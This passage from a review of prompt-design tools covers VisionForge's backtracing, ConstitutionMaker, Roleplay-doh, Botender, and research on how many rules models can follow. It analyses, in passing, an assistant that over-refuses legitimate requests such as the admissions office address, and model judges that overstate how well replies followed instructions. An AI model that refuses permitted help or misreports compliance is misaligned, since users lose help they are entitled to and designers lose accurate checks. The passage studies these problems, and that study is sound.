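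Simulated users can't reveal failures on requests they never make, like the one for the professor's email address. Kirk and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations from current news topics, and a designer could also collect opening messages from a few real users. How much these steps would help is unknown. The comparisons in SimulatorArena, PRISM-X and *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* covered style, topics, ratings and results, but none counted how many of the failures real users encounter also appear in simulation.

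Even a small trial with real users is better than a large simulation for estimating the failure rate itself. In the example, 1,000 simulated conversations would almost always give an estimate between 2.7% and 5.1%, far below the true 13.4%. A trial with 50 real students would usually give an estimate between 4% and 23%, which is a wide range but centred on the true rate.

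## Turning conversations and feedback into rules

An instruction in the system prompt has to work in conversations other than the one that was flagged. Writing one therefore requires working out what led to the bad reply and then stating what the chatbot should do in such cases. VisionForge uses a language model for both steps. In other tools, a person comments on the replies and a language model turns the comments into rules.

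### Conversation backtracing

Park and colleagues call their technique conversation backtracing. When VisionForge flags a conversation, it has GPT-4 read the messages before the failure and identify the trigger. The prompt for this step contains no worked examples, because they might bias the model towards similar triggers. GPT-4 also writes how the chatbot should respond to that trigger instead. Over several conversations, this produces a list of triggers, each with a response.

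For Professor Shah's assistant, the triggers included collaboration opportunities, career trajectories, mentoring style and lab environment. An entry in the list might be that when a student asks about mentoring style, the assistant should describe what is publicly known and point to the lab's website.

Park and colleagues define triggers as phrases that cause the model to produce the forbidden behaviour. They reason that a specific sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) probably leads to the failure, because a language model turns one sequence of tokens into another. But the model's input also includes the system prompt and the chatbot's own earlier replies, so this doesn't show that the user's words are responsible. The triggers in the example are also broad topics rather than phrases, and together they cover much of what a prospective student would ask about.

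### Whether the trigger caused the failure

A topic that comes up in most conversations will also come up before most failures. Suppose Ana asks about mentoring in nine conversations out of ten, and her question has no effect on whether the assistant suggests contacting the professor. The chance that all four flagged conversations include the question is 66% (0.9⁴), and a model given only those four could easily identify the question as the cause.

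The real cause could be that the assistant doesn't know the answer, so it refers the student to someone who does. One handwritten prompt in Park and colleagues' user study offers some evidence for this. The prompt listed no topics to watch for but told the chatbot that it knew a lot about the professor, and the chatbot rarely suggested contacting her.

A rule can be useful even when it misidentifies the trigger, since an instruction about mentoring questions repeats the ban in a concrete setting. But if the assistant refers students to the professor whenever it lacks facts, it may still do so on topics that are not on the list, such as funding.

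Park and colleagues did not test their triggers by removing or replacing them. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) explain why such a test matters for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. When an agent fails, a person or model commonly reads the finished transcript and names the reason. They argue that reading alone can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the failure. To tell them apart, a tester has to return to a point before the failure, change only what the explanation names, and let the same system continue.

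This is fairly easy with a chatbot that has no files or tools, because the conversation is nearly all there is to restore. The designer could keep everything up to Ana's mentoring question, replace that question with one about application deadlines, and generate 20 replies to each version. If the assistant suggests contacting the professor in 16 replies to the original and 15 to the altered version, the mentoring question made little difference. If it does so in only two replies to the altered version, the question probably contributed.

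The designer needs the 20 replies to the original question because a chatbot's replies vary by chance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that even a replay that looks faithful can differ from the original. They saved a software environment at 24 points and ran a fixed script from restored copies. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases, and in 20 when simulated tools failed more often. The saved copies did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers.

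*CausalFlow* (2026), a tool for agents, counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. That standard would be too loose for a chatbot whose replies vary. If the assistant behaves well in 20% of replays anyway, five irrelevant replacements have a 67% chance of producing at least one success. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), another tool for agents, instead measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts, which is closer to comparing two sets of 20 replies. Its developer validated it only on artificial cases with a known cause.

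Sometimes the cause is something the chatbot said earlier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using conversations like Laban and Hayashi's, in which the user reveals a task piece by piece. They took 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. For each reply except the last, they replaced only that reply with "Acknowledged", resent the user's later messages unchanged, and let the model answer them again.

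In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these replacements improved the result, but on average 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation left it unchanged. Li and colleagues tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of the improvements may be luck. Their tasks were also things like maths and coding rather than avoiding a forbidden behaviour. Still, Professor Shah's assistant could fail in a similar way. If it tells Ana early on that the professor welcomes enquiries, it may later build on that by suggesting an email. Backtracing looks for triggers in the user's messages, so it would probably identify Ana's latest question as the trigger instead of the assistant's earlier reply.

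*Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024) found that models asked to improve a prompt had difficulty identifying why the target model had failed. Newer models may diagnose failures better, but confirming the cause would still require a replay.

### From a comment to a principle

*ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) starts from a person's reactions instead of a model's diagnosis. The tool turns these reactions into principles, which are single rules in ordinary language. The term "principle" comes from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model rewrites its own replies to comply with written principles and then learns from the rewritten versions. ConstitutionMaker adds each principle to the chatbot's prompt without training the model.

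The researchers first watched eight professionals at a large technology company write principles without help. The participants found it difficult to put their reactions into words and then to turn those words into something the chatbot could follow. For example, someone might dislike that a chatbot didn't introduce itself and still not know how to phrase the rule. Principles generally worked better when they specified what the chatbot should do and when, such as introduce itself at the start of the conversation.

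In ConstitutionMaker, the designer chats with the target chatbot and sees three possible replies at every turn. For each reply there are three ways to give feedback. When 14 people tried the tool, they produced 95 principles, 14 of which they wrote directly. The other 81 came from feedback:

| Feedback | What the person does | What the model does | Principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praise ("kudos") | Picks or writes a reason why the reply is good | Suggests three reasons, then turns the chosen one into a principle | 40 |
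| Criticism | Picks or writes a reason why the reply is bad | Suggests three reasons, turns the chosen one into a principle, then generates new replies | 28 |
| Rewriting | Edits the reply | Describes how the two versions differ, then writes a principle from the difference | 13 |

For praise and criticism, the model writes the principle using a prompt that contains worked examples and the conversation so far, which helps it work out when the rule should apply. One participant told a holiday-planning chatbot about a week in Japan and immediately received a seven-day itinerary. She wrote that the reply didn't take the user's interests into account. The model turned this into a rule that when the user mentions a location, the chatbot should ask about their interests before offering an itinerary. Her complaint didn't mention locations or timing, so the model had to get those from the conversation.

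The rewriting prompt has the model describe the difference between the two replies before it writes the rule. Petridis and colleagues report that this captured the difference better than their earlier versions, which skipped this step. Whichever kind of feedback they use, designers can edit the resulting rule, rewind the conversation and check whether the chatbot now follows it.

People usually picked one of the model's suggested reasons when they praised a reply (for 37 of the 40 resulting principles), but usually wrote their own when they criticised one (for 20 of the 28). Perhaps people who dislike a reply often have a specific complaint that isn't among the model's suggestions.

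But one participant disliked a food chatbot's answer about pizzerias and couldn't explain why until he read the suggestions. He said afterwards that they had given him "at least one of many potential reasons". The suggestions can help designers explain their reactions, but they also allow the model to influence what designers decide they want. A plausible suggestion may become a rule even if it wasn't what originally bothered the designer.

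In *Botender*, a tool for communities that design a chatbot together, users judge example cases and then edit the prompt by hand. Some wanted more help with the editing. Its developers propose that future tools suggest changes based on people's feedback and let users adopt, revise or ignore them. They advise against full automation because communities often want to keep control of the systems they use.

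### The kinds of rule people write

Petridis and colleagues collected 79 principles from their first group of professionals, for chatbots ranging from a chemistry tutor to a travel agent. They divided the principles into unconditional ones, which apply to every reply, and conditional ones, which apply only in certain circumstances.

| Type | What it governs or depends on | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
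| Unconditional | Personality | Act grumpy all the time |
| Unconditional | Limits on content | Talk only about planning a holiday |
| Unconditional | Form | Keep replies to 20 words |
| Conditional | The whole conversation | Produce an itinerary once the user has given all the necessary information |
| Conditional | The user's latest message | If the user ate a certain cuisine last night, recommend another |
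| Conditional | What the chatbot is about to do | When listing suggestions, write them as ordinary text rather than bullet points |

A chatbot can carry out some conditional principles in one reply, such as asking for the user's location before recommending a restaurant, but others take several replies. One participant wanted a role-playing game to put small obstacles in the player's way and prevent success on the first attempt, so the chatbot had to keep track of what had already happened.

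The ban on suggesting contact with Professor Shah is an unconditional limit on content. Backtracing breaks it into rules that depend on what the user has brought up. These are useful when a topic causes the failure, but a poor fit when the chatbot's own behaviour causes it. If the assistant sends students to the professor whenever it lacks the facts, a better rule would depend on its next action: "When you don't know the answer, say so and link to the department's website." That rule would cover mentoring, funding and topics that no simulated student has raised yet.

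### Rules that are too vague or too narrow

People who wrote principles without ConstitutionMaker's feedback features often made them too vague. One told a food chatbot to be "cognizant of the user's dietary preferences", when he wanted it to ask about preferences and allergies before making a meal plan. Such vague principles often had no effect on the replies.

Ordinary feedback to chatbots has the same weakness. *Feedback by Design* (2026), an interview study, found that people's comments often lacked the detail a chatbot would need to act on them. The comments were also almost entirely about particular outputs rather than how the person and the chatbot should work together over time.

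ConstitutionMaker sometimes had the opposite problem and produced "over-specified" rules, though Petridis and colleagues say these were rare. One participant praised a holiday chatbot for asking about the user's budget. He liked that it was gathering information before making suggestions, but the resulting principle mentioned only the budget. From then on, the chatbot asked only about the budget.

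A single reply fits many possible rules. The budget question could be an example of asking about money, practical limits, or anything at all before recommending a destination. The model had to infer which one the participant meant, and it chose the narrowest. Every trigger in VisionForge is similarly ambiguous, since a question about mentoring style could lead to a rule about mentoring, the professor, or anything the assistant doesn't know.

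Rules written one reply at a time can also contradict each other. A participant who wanted more hotels told the chatbot to give at least ten recommendations. Later he wanted a decisive answer, so he told it to give only one. The chatbot then alternated between the two.

Petridis and colleagues attribute these problems partly to designers constantly switching between playing the user and designing the chatbot. One participant wanted to finish a conversation before commenting on it. The researchers suggested having a simulated user talk to the chatbot, so that designers could read the full conversation and then criticise it. VisionForge later automated such conversations, but it also had a model do the criticism.

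### Asking the person questions

A tool can also draw out preferences by asking about them. Ein-Dor, Toledo-Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Prompt Engineering*, built a system for people who need the same task done on many texts, such as summarising film reviews. The person supplies at least three texts and doesn't have to label them or write a first prompt. The rest happens in a chat:

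1. A model reads three of the texts and asks about preferences they suggest. For film reviews, it might ask whether the summaries should cover the plot, the reviewer's opinion or both.
2. It drafts an instruction, which the person can change or approve.
3. The system runs the approved instruction on the three texts.
4. The model goes through the outputs with the person one at a time and corrects each until the person accepts it.
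5. The model reviews all the comments and, if necessary, revises the instruction so that it would produce the accepted outputs directly. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

In step 3, the system gives the model that performs the task only the instruction and the text, not the chat that produced them. This prevents an instruction from seeming to work only because the model has just read the person's explanations. ConstitutionMaker's rewind feature is a weaker test because it tries a new principle in the conversation that prompted it.

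In an example from Ein-Dor and colleagues, the initial instruction was to give the main claims in each debate, grouped by topic, in one or two concise sentences per claim. By the 24th turn, the instruction also included rules to leave out specific examples and split complex claims into simpler ones. By the 34th, it included a rule to avoid repetition. These additions apply to any debate. Waiting for comments on all three outputs before revising the instruction may help to avoid over-specified rules, although the researchers didn't test this.

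Twelve people with prompting experience used the system to write instructions for summaries, taking an average of 32 turns and 25 minutes. Four ended up with the instruction drafted before they had seen any outputs, so questions alone were sometimes enough. The other eight discovered further preferences only after seeing outputs, and changed their instructions.

The participants then compared summaries without knowing which prompt had produced them. They generally preferred summaries from their own instruction to those from a generic one-sentence prompt, which is unsurprising because the generic prompt contained none of their preferences. Adding their approved outputs to the instruction as examples did not significantly improve on the instruction alone. For these summaries, at least, the written rules seem to have captured about as much as the examples did.

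The questions in step 1 are about texts, which simulated conversations could supply for a new chatbot. For example, before VisionForge flags anything, a model could read five of Ana's conversations and ask the designer whether the assistant may give directions to the professor's office.

### What a person adds

Even a model that can name triggers, suggest criticisms and ask the right questions may still need a person's feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether models can correct their mistakes as well without feedback as with it.

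They first had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in o3's answers to 500 difficult questions. It produced 2,000 flawed answers by reversing cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping one name or number for another, or inverting the logic. For each error, it also wrote a short comment in the style of a user explaining how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised every answer with and without the comment, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had fixed the error.

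The researchers also collected 1,000 examples from real conversations in which a user had complained about or corrected an answer.

| Answers | Model revising them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

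(The paper's text instead gives 43% and 78% for Qwen3-8B on planted errors.) Even a comment that only said the answer was wrong increased the share of planted errors that were fixed, by about 3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10 for Qwen3-8B.

The results for planted errors show that giving the revising model information it lacks is useful, but a model wrote that feedback. The evidence for human feedback comes from the real conversations, where the measurement is weaker. There the judge checked whether a revision did what the user had asked, which favours the version written with access to the request. The judge also agreed poorly with a human annotator. Kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

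Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better answer between that revision and the one made without feedback, without showing it the feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected answer 55% of the time with planted errors and only 34% of the time with real conversations. Further analysis suggested that it favoured improvements in style over corrections of substance.

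Models also seem to have trouble recognising corrections they couldn't have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it picked the corrected answer 88% of the time for errors it could fix without help, but 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. VisionForge uses GPT-4 throughout, so when GPT-4 checks the chatbot's replies, it may miss the same problems it missed when it wrote them. A person reading the conversations, including those VisionForge didn't flag, could catch some of these failures.

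Don-Yehiya and colleagues also filtered users' personal preferences out of the experiment, because they wanted feedback that would improve an answer for anyone who asked the same question. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The filter kept only 48% of the real feedback.

That distinction matters for tools that learn from a chatbot's users. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes a prompt for extracting a list of rules from a question, the chatbot's answer and the user's follow-up comments. A rule that all pasta must be vegan would suit the user who asked for it but annoy most others. For the designer of a vegan restaurant's chatbot, though, the same rule would be essential to the behaviour specification.

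Professor Shah's no-contact policy is also a preference. A model can find conversations in which the policy is hard to follow, but it can't determine from them whether giving directions to her office would break it. The designer also knows who the students are. The rewritten prompt has the assistant refer prospective students to classmates and teaching assistants they don't have yet. A designer could have corrected this by checking the suggested responses before VisionForge added them to the prompt.

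## Rewriting the prompt and checking the result

VisionForge adds the triggers and responses to the chatbot's prompt with a single request to GPT-4. The request instructs GPT-4 to help a user build a chatbot, incorporate the list of triggers and responses, and reply with a modified system prompt.

GPT-4 can change any part of the prompt in this step, not just add to it. Park and colleagues describe no automatic comparison of the new version with the old one, so the designer has to notice if something useful has disappeared.

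### The prompt before and after

The finished prompt for Professor Shah's assistant is about 170 words long. In the user study, a participant working by hand on a similar task about a real professor, Jennifer Golbeck, wrote a 34-word prompt, which is a fair example of what a designer might start with.

| | Handwritten prompt | VisionForge's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | Assistant for a professor, answering a graduate student's questions about research | Assistant to Professor Shah, for prospective graduate students |
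| Ban on suggesting contact | Applies to every reply | Applies when the user asks about one of ten topics |
| What to do instead | Not specified | Give public information and suggest databases, journals, forums, study groups, advisers and others |
| Tone | Not specified | Proactive, positive and helpful |

The new prompt's main advantage is that it gives the assistant somewhere else to send students. But the rewriting weakened the ban by tying it to a list of topics, such as the professor's ongoing projects and her department. The list omits mentoring style and career trajectories, which were among the triggers VisionForge had found. Another sentence in the prompt lets students gather information "with minimal intervention from professors", which the assistant could take as permission to suggest a short email.

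The finished prompt also leaves out some detail. VisionForge had collected a separate response for each trigger, but the prompt has one response for all ten topics.

A designer could repair this prompt by putting the ban in a separate sentence and keeping the topics as examples. The most successful VisionForge prompt for the Golbeck task has this structure. It starts with a general instruction to help students without suggesting direct contact, followed by separate instructions for research enquiries, the lab and other topics.

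### Why the new prompts might work better

Park and colleagues offer three explanations for the improvement they saw in their user study. VisionForge's prompts spell out what the chatbot should do in different situations, they use commands instead of describing a desired outcome, and they give the chatbot a more specific role than "helpful agent".

The researchers did not test any of these explanations separately, and their examples for the last two are handwritten prompts. Two participants banned contact with Professor Golbeck in the same words, but one also wrote that the chatbot knew a lot about her. That prompt got an avoidance score of 94 out of 100, compared with 46 for the other. The score is higher the longer a chatbot keeps talking without the forbidden behaviour. The prompts also differed in how they described the student and whether they named the university, so the chatbot's role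 may not explain the whole gap.

The example for commands comes from the study's other task, a chatbot that gives feedback on poems and must never compliment the poet. The best handwritten prompt, which scored 94, tells the chatbot to mention only weaknesses and possible improvements. The worst, which scored 24, says "Providing compliments is not useful." However, the best prompt also calls the chatbot a poetry critic and says which aspects of a poem it can discuss, so it has all three features that Park and colleagues consider important.

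VisionForge's least successful prompt scored only 58 on the same task. It forbids compliments of any kind but also asks for "balanced" feedback, and it tells the chatbot to offer subtle validation when users want something positive. A balanced review of a poem would normally mention its strengths, so these instructions probably work against the ban.

Testing the explanations would take fairly little work. A researcher could change only the sentence about the chatbot's role, run the same simulated users against both versions, and then do the same for the commands and the list of situations.

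### What happens as rules accumulate

The poetry prompt already had problems after one session. Park and colleagues warn that as a prompt gets longer, its instructions may increasingly conflict and further automatic rewriting may become less effective.

Even without conflicts, a longer list of rules is harder to follow in full. If a model follows each rule in 98% of replies and its failures are independent, it follows all the rules in 82% of replies when there are ten (0.98¹⁰), but in only 45% when there are 40. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found a similar pattern in experiments. Models remained fairly accurate on individual instructions, but the share of answers that satisfied every instruction fell steadily as the number of instructions grew. Some instructions also became much harder to follow when combined with others.

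In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tried to measure how many rules a model can handle. Each rule required GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program could check every replacement. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules. When it had to replace every word in the text, it maintained that accuracy only up to 18 or 19 rules.

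Stronger models can follow more rules at once, but they also have limits. IFScale, a 2025 benchmark, tested 20 models on writing a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. According to Kutomanov's review of the field, even the best model included only 68% of the words when there were 500. Some reasoning models were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while other models declined steadily from the start. Most errors were omissions.

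*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested whether how rules are presented matters, using between 10 and 160 rules in various formats, in either the system prompt or the user's message. Kutomanov reports that once there were 80 rules, almost every answer from all five models broke at least one, regardless of the rules' format or placement.

Professor Shah's assistant has far fewer rules than this, and newer models can probably follow more rules than most of the models in the experiments. The tests were also unusually demanding because every rule applied to every answer, whereas a rule about mentoring matters only when a student asks about mentoring. But the model has to recognise when a conditional rule applies. Kutomanov's review mentions the AgentIF benchmark, which uses long instructions from real AI agents, including many conditional ones. The best model tested followed fewer than 30% of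 these instructions completely.

The review includes a more encouraging result for VisionForge. In a 2026 experiment, models had to follow rules about the form of an answer while doing increasingly difficult tasks. Compliance fell by 2% to 21%, but compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. However, a ban on suggesting contact may be harder to follow than a ban that concerns only form, because it depends on what the reply means.

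A new rule can also make replies worse that used to be fine. Suppose the designer responds to a failure by telling the assistant never to provide contact details for university staff. The assistant might stop suggesting emails to Professor Shah but also refuse to give out the admissions office's address. VisionForge would not flag this refusal, because it checks conversations only for the forbidden behaviour.

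### Checking every reply

One way to deal with an imperfect prompt is to check each reply before the user sees it. *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated patients that trainee counsellors can practise with. Here the simulated patient is the target chatbot, and an experienced counsellor is its designer. The designer talks to the patient and comments on its replies, and a language model turns the comments into principles, much as in ConstitutionMaker. One principle is that the patient should respond to encouragement with hesitation.

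In an early version, GPT-4 simply received the principles in its prompt. Four of the researchers talked to simulated patients that counsellors had created and found 55 of 276 replies (20%) less than fully satisfactory. Sometimes GPT-4 followed only some of the principles or applied one in the wrong situation, for instance by being hesitant when nobody had offered encouragement. Other replies were awkward, such as a patient saying "Hi" mid-conversation.

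The researchers then added a procedure for checking the replies:

1. A model turns each principle into simple yes-or-no questions. A principle about using short sentences and avoiding words like "anxious" becomes two questions.
2. The model adds questions about ordinary conversational standards, such as whether the reply is consistent with what the patient said earlier.
3. After GPT-4 drafts a reply, the model decides which questions apply to the current situation and answers those.
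4. If any answer is no, the model rewrites the reply.

To test the procedure, Louie and colleagues selected 40 points in conversations where GPT-4's replies had contained these kinds of error. Counsellors then ranked new replies generated with and without the checks. The checked reply followed the principles better in 35% of cases and worse in 5%, and the rest were ties. The checks also reduced the share of awkward replies from 15% (six replies) to 2.5% (one reply). When the researchers left out the questions from step 2, the share stayed at 15%.

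The advantage was smaller when counsellors ranked the replies overall, with 30% wins and 15% losses. They sometimes preferred a reply that seemed realistic even though it followed the principles less closely. Because the researchers chose difficult cases, the results don't show how much the checks improve a typical reply.

In the main study, 25 counsellors each created one patient from a written description alone and another by adding principles. They wrote 123 principles, with a median of five per patient. On a seven-point scale, they rated the patients with principles 0.8 points higher for authenticity (6.04 against 5.24) and 0.64 points higher for readiness as a training partner. But the counsellors knew which patients contained their own principles. When five counsellors judged transcripts without knowing which version they were reading, the gains were 0.31 and 0.39 points, which were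 still statistically significant. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the principles.

VisionForge already checks for the forbidden behaviour during simulation. A designer could run the same check on real conversations and have a model rewrite any reply that fails, which would catch some failures that the prompt doesn't prevent. This would make replies slower and more expensive, and it would depend on the check being accurate. In the experiments with up to ten instructions described above, a model judged that 66% of answers to ten-instruction prompts followed every instruction. According to Kutomanov, a program that checked the answers found that only 21% did.

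Splitting principles into smaller questions may make a judge more reliable, but it doesn't resolve contradictions between them. If one principle requires the poetry chatbot to acknowledge a poem's strengths and another forbids praise, no rewritten reply can satisfy both.

### Growing a test set alongside the prompt

A designer has to recheck earlier cases to find out whether a new rule has broken something that used to work. Software developers call this regression testing, and they do it by rerunning old tests after each change to a program. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool that does the same for prompts and adds new tests as the designer discovers failures.

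Their example is a bank's chatbot that should answer only questions about finance. One round works like this:

1. **Find a failure.** A model writes user messages that are likely to be difficult under the current prompt, and the designer marks the chatbot's responses as correct or incorrect. Perhaps the chatbot refuses to explain how to manage a credit score during a job search because the question mentions employment.
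2. **Record the reason.** The designer chooses one of two suggested explanations or writes one. In this case, the reason might be that the chatbot should answer questions about credit scores in any context.
3. **Try similar cases.** The model writes three more messages to which the reason should apply, and the designer labels the responses. If the chatbot handles some of them correctly, the designer can make the reason more specific.
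4. **Revise the prompt.** The model suggests a change based on the reason and the labels, which the designer can accept, edit or reject.
5. **Rerun the tests.** The new cases join the test set, and the chatbot responds to every case again using the revised prompt. A model labels the responses provisionally, with the designer's earlier labels as examples. The designer sees the old and new responses side by side and can correct the labels.

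Steps 2 and 3 help prevent rules that fit only one case. One ConstitutionMaker participant praised a question about budgets, and the praise was turned into a rule about only budgets. The participant might have noticed the problem after seeing three similar conversations.

Lee and Kahng first tested the tool on simulated designers with fixed policies for moderating online comments. One designer rejected any comment containing profanity or insults, while another accepted harsh language but not extreme hate speech or threats. The researchers wrote the policies as if-then rules, so they did not need a language model to play the designer. On 20 real comments that the tool had not used, one round raised accuracy from 40% to 50%. A version without the reasons and similar cases reached only 43%.

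They then had 16 university students in South Korea each write two moderation prompts, one for a campus forum and one for restaurant reviews. Each student used the full tool for one prompt and a basic editor for the other, with up to ten minutes for each. The basic editor could run test cases, but the students had to write the cases themselves and revise the prompt without suggestions.

| Average per student | Basic editor | Full tool |
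| --- | --- | --- |
| Test cases | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Saved versions of the prompt | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Words in the prompt | 81 | 111 |
| Policy statements in the prompt | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Agreement with the student's own labels (F1) | 0.56 | 0.69 |

For the last row, the students labelled 20 real comments themselves, and the researchers compared these labels with the model's decisions. F1 combines the share of the model's positive decisions that were right with the share of actual positives it found, and a perfect score is 1. The improvement was statistically significant.

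The prompts became longer but did not contain significantly more rules. Instead, more students included examples (nine of the 16, compared with two) and exceptions or limits (13, compared with nine). A longer prompt may therefore be less of a problem when the extra words explain existing rules.

The full tool differed from the basic editor in several ways, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from rerunning old cases. Lee and Kahng acknowledge that their method doesn't fully deal with conflicting policies. One participant wanted to hide old cases whose responses no longer changed.

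Regression testing would be harder for Professor Shah's assistant, because its test cases are conversations. The designer could save Ana's conversation up to her question about mentoring and generate a new reply with the new prompt, but the assistant's earlier replies would still come from the old one. Restarting the conversation would avoid this, but Ana might never ask the same question.

### Cases for a group to argue about

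*Botender* also saves and reruns test cases, but it is for groups whose members may disagree about what their chatbot should do. Members of a community on Discord, a group chat platform, design a shared bot by writing tasks for it. Each task has a trigger, which describes when the bot should respond, and an action, which describes how. For example, one community had its bot respond to angry language like an old-time cowboy calming his horse.

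When someone posts a message, one model decides which task applies, if any, and another writes the response using that task's instructions. This should reduce interference between rules, since the model writing the response doesn't have to follow the other tasks' instructions.

Botender looks for three problems in each task: ambiguous wording, wording that is too narrow, and possible harm to the community, such as discouraging people from taking part. It uses the same steps for each problem:

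1. A model looks for phrases in the task that could cause the problem. "Inappropriate language", for instance, is ambiguous.
2. Another model writes a message that might expose the problem, and chooses a channel for it.
3. The bot responds to the message.
4. A third model judges whether the response really illustrates the problem, and discards the case if it doesn't.

A final model selects five of the remaining cases. Community members give the responses a thumbs up or thumbs down, discuss them, and edit the task. Whenever someone tests an edit, Botender reruns the saved cases and generates new ones. The editor must vote on at least one case before saving the change, and by default three members must approve a proposal before anyone can deploy it.

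Botender's developers compared these cases with ordinary generated test cases in a survey of 90 people who had experience with online communities. Each person read one of nine bot prompts and five cases of each type, without knowing how they had been produced. Participants agreed more strongly that Botender's cases revealed ways to improve the prompt (an average rating of 4.1, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary cases) and that people might disagree about the response (3.9 compared with 3.2). When asked which complete set revealed more problems, most participants chose Botender's.

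The developers then had 31 people in six Discord communities use the system for five days. The participants created 137 proposals and deployed 69 tasks. Botender had generated 95% of the 800 test cases they saved. They gave a reason for each edit to a proposal, and 59% of edits responded to specific cases while 37% addressed general issues. One group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing how dismissive its responses were.

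This is good evidence that concrete cases lead people to revise instructions. It is weaker evidence that the instructions improve, because the field study had no comparison group and the developers did not independently measure how well the finished bots behaved. Participants also had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, so some of the activity was compulsory.

For Professor Shah's assistant, the professor and the admissions staff could vote on whether giving directions to her office counts as suggesting contact. If they disagreed, they would find out before a student asked for directions.

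Botender doesn't look for conflicts between tasks, though, and some participants wanted it to. Rerunning saved cases can reveal a conflict only if one of the cases involves both tasks.

### When to stop

Park and colleagues do not say when a designer should stop revising. In their example, the four flagged conversations determined when to write a new prompt, but not whether the new prompt was good enough.

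People often stop when they run out of time or patience. One of five practitioners interviewed by Lee and Kahng spent two months adjusting prompts and said that in the end "we just had to settle". Another described three developers trying about 100 queries over an hour or two, then finalising the system prompt if the results looked good.

Waiting until the score stops rising is more systematic, but a prompt can stop improving long before it works well. Lee and Kahng ran their simulated designers through eight rounds of revision. Average accuracy rose from 41% to 52% in the first round, then more slowly to 59% by the seventh, and did not improve in the eighth. The prompts still got about four in ten comments wrong, even though the simulated designers' standards never changed. Real designers may revise their standards as they see more cases, so they have even less reason to expect a final version.

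A VisionForge designer might instead stop as soon as a batch of simulated conversations contains no failures. With small batches, this can happen by luck, and it becomes more likely the more batches the designer runs. Suppose a chatbot fails in 20% of conversations and the designer runs five at a time, rewriting the prompt after each batch with a failure, but the rewrites never help. The chance of at least one batch without failures is 33% after one attempt and 86% after five, and the designer would probably credit the latest rewrite for the result.

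A better approach is to run a separate final test with simulated users that played no part in the rewriting. If 59 conversations with these users contain no failures, the designer can be fairly confident that the chatbot fails in fewer than 5% of conversations with similar users. If the test reveals a failure and the designer changes the prompt in response, the next test needs new conversations.

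## Comparison with prompts written by hand

To test whether VisionForge leads to better chatbots than ordinary prompt writing, Park and colleagues had 12 people each build one chatbot with it and another in a plain prompt editor. The chatbots were Professor Golbeck's assistant, which was not allowed to suggest contact, and the poetry critic, which was not allowed to give compliments. The researchers chose these bans because earlier work suggested that language models have trouble following them.

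The results come from a March 2025 preprint. The same three researchers have since published *"Un-default" Behavior Tuning* (2026) at IUI, a conference on intelligent user interfaces. Its subtitle is almost the same as the preprint's title, so the 2026 paper is probably the peer-reviewed version.

### Twelve people and two editors

The participants came from computer science or AI-related departments at four American universities. Seven were graduate students, two were researchers, two were administrators and one was a professor. All had written prompts before, nine of them for work, so VisionForge was compared with fairly practised prompt writers.

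The plain editor had only the features of existing tools such as OpenAI's playground. Participants wrote a system prompt, typed messages as a user would, read the replies and edited the prompt. The researchers made the two editors look alike and introduced both as versions of VisionForge with different strengths, so participants had less reason to favour the one the researchers had invented.

Each participant used both editors, in random order. With each editor, they first practised on a chatbot for visitors to New York that must not suggest Times Square or the Empire State Building. They then had 15 minutes to build the real chatbot, though they could stop early. They could look things up online.

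### The avoidance score

The researchers gave each chatbot an avoidance score from 0 to 100, based on ten conversations with a simulated user. Each conversation ended after ten messages, or sooner if the chatbot showed the forbidden behaviour. A chatbot that never showed it scored 100.

The paper gives no formula for the scores below 100. Ten conversations of ten messages make 100 messages, so the score may be the number of messages exchanged before a failure, added up across the conversations. In that case, a chatbot would score 90 if it failed immediately in one conversation and never in the other nine, but also if it failed on the tenth message of every conversation. The score therefore can't be read as the share of conversations that went well.

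The paper also doesn't specify whether a person or a model decided when a failure had occurred. That decision is easy when an assistant tells a student to email the professor, but harder with a poetry critic that calls an image "effective", which could be a compliment or just analysis.

### Fewer bad chatbots

VisionForge chatbots had higher median scores in both tasks, and participants covered more topics while testing them:

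| | Assistant, VisionForge | Assistant, plain editor | Poetry, VisionForge | Poetry, plain editor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median avoidance score | 96 | 77 | 93 | 44 |
| Spread of scores (probably the standard deviation) | 3.6 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 |
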